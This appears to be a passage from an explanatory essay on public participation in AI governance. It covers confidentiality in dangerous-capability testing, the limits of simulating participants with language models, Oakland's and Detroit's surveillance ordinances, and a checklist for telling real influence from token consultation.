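Companies keep some of their work secret for commercial reasons. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that even publishing details of a participatory project could reveal intellectual property. Companies can often address this with a confidentiality agreement, and participants rarely need to see source code to say how a product might harm them.

The need for secrecy is a much stronger objection to involving the public when a model may have dangerous capabilities. Opening these tests to the public would be reckless, because if testers get the model to explain how to make a biological weapon, every extra person who sees the answer increases the risk of a leak. There is also no obvious group to invite, since a pandemic could affect everyone.

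The public could still help decide what to do about the results. People who live near a chemical plant can discuss safety distances and alarms without learning how to make the chemicals. Similarly, a public panel could recommend how much risk justifies delaying a model, who should have access to it, and how quickly a company must report an accident. A few representatives with security clearance could check that the public summary matched the secret evidence, but they couldn't fully explain their conclusions to the people they represented, so this would require more trust than ordinary participation. An independent body should decide what stays secret, because a company might call information dangerous when it is only embarrassing.

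### Can a language model stand in for people?

Instead of recruiting people, a developer could ask a language model to answer as a night-shift nurse or a disabled parent would. It could collect thousands of answers in an afternoon without paying for anyone's travel or time. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) cites proposals to replace people in this way in psychology, social science and design, and concludes that models can complement human participants but not replace them.

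412 Food Rescue's models and OpenAI's test of its own rules showed that software can predict many of the choices people make. But in both cases, real people supplied the answers used to train the software or check it. A company that used simulated people from the start would have no real answers to check them against.

A good average can also hide poor results for a small group. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of most people's choices but only 50% of the choices made by a minority, who are 5% of the population. Its overall accuracy is still 88% (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50%), although on yes-or-no questions its predictions for the minority are no better than a coin toss. The people in that minority may be the ones the system is most likely to harm.

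In *The illusion of artificial inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing participants with simulations undermines the representation of their interests, their inclusion and power in the project, and the understanding researchers gain from working with them. More accurate simulations might represent people's interests better but would not give anyone power. A simulated tenant can't withdraw consent, complain after launch or organise the neighbours. A manager who dislikes the simulated answers can also change the prompt and run it again, which is much easier than sending staff back to real people for different answers.

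Researchers could still test a questionnaire on a model to find confusing questions before giving it to people. Agnew and colleagues also allow for AI that supports human participation. Simulation becomes a problem when an organisation presents simulated answers as the views of the people affected.

### How campaigners in Oakland won the power to object

In Oakland, California, public opposition limited a surveillance system, and people then gained a lasting role in later decisions. The city and its port had planned the Domain Awareness Center, which would combine camera feeds and other data from across the city. Residents and civil liberties groups campaigned against it, and in 2014 the city council confined it to the port. At that stage, the campaigners' power came from organisation and publicity. Their campaign could work because elected councillors still controlled the project.

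The campaign also led to a change in the law. Pandey and Saxena report that the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016 and later passed an ordinance covering new surveillance technology. Before approving such technology, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and decide that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. The original centre was not an AI system in the present sense, but the ordinance also covers tools that interpret images, such as cameras that read number plates.

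In Detroit, opponents had to act much later. The police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or council approval. Residents and civil rights groups spoke against it at several council hearings, but the council voted to renew it in 2020. A 2021 ordinance required a public hearing and a council vote before the police could use new surveillance technology, but it let them continue or expand surveillance without approval in "exigent circumstances", which they could define themselves. Timing probably partly explains the different results, although the two cities' politics also differ.

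Oakland's law has not guaranteed that officials cooperate. A lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents that the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, so it had little chance of discovering what officials did not disclose. The council can also reject the commission's advice, so residents have a right to influence the decision but cannot veto it.

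Pandey and Saxena see Oakland's success as a partial escape from the legibility trap, and its difficulties as the trap reappearing elsewhere. This explanation is so flexible that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. But their comparison does identify a practical difference. Allegheny County could report that it had consulted people, while Oakland's council had to consider the commission's advice before it could approve anything.

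Workers can get similar power from a union and a contract. Ajmani and colleagues mention the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI's threat to their jobs. The contract that ended the strike in 2023 barred studios from requiring writers to use AI. The writers could win this because studios needed their work. Participatory design also began with support from organised labour. Its early UTOPIA project in Scandinavia produced a legal agreement backed by trade unions. Families whom a county scores for child neglect have no work to withhold, so they depend more on publicity, elections and the law.

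### Signs of real influence

A reader who wants to judge a claim about participation can ask a few questions:

| Question | Sign of real influence | Sign of token consultation |
|---|---|---|
| When did people join? | Before the organisation settled the system's purpose or signed a contract | When only the interface was still open |
| Who took part? | People the system could harm, including those who don't use it | Only customers, experts or spokespeople, described as "the community" |
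| What could they decide? | Specific matters, including whether to go ahead | Nothing specific; the organisation "welcomed feedback" |
| What happened to their views? | The organisation published each main suggestion with the change it led to or the reason for refusing | The organisation published the number of meetings |
| What if the organisation ignored them? | It would lose something it needed, such as legal approval, labour or data | Nothing |
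| What could they do after launch? | Get information, complain and have the system changed | Nothing, because the project had ended |

The timing and consequences of participation probably matter most. *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that participation tends to feel tokenistic if it starts after an organisation has fixed its objectives and data, and recommends that cities involve people when commissioning and buying AI. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* counts influence only if it is documented and can be linked to a change in the system or its governance. Mushkani similarly asks for details of who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how their views reached those decisions.

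It also helps to know who ran the process. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies "participation brokers", the people who bring participants and developers together. A broker employed by the developer may feel pressure to deliver convenient answers, and has less freedom to report bad news than one who works for a tenants' group or a union.

The most convincing evidence that consultation had an effect is a sacrifice by the organisation, such as delaying a launch or dropping a feature it wanted. A genuine consultation can also leave the design unchanged if participants liked the plan. The organisation should then be able to show what they said in favour of the plan and what it had agreed to change if they had objected.
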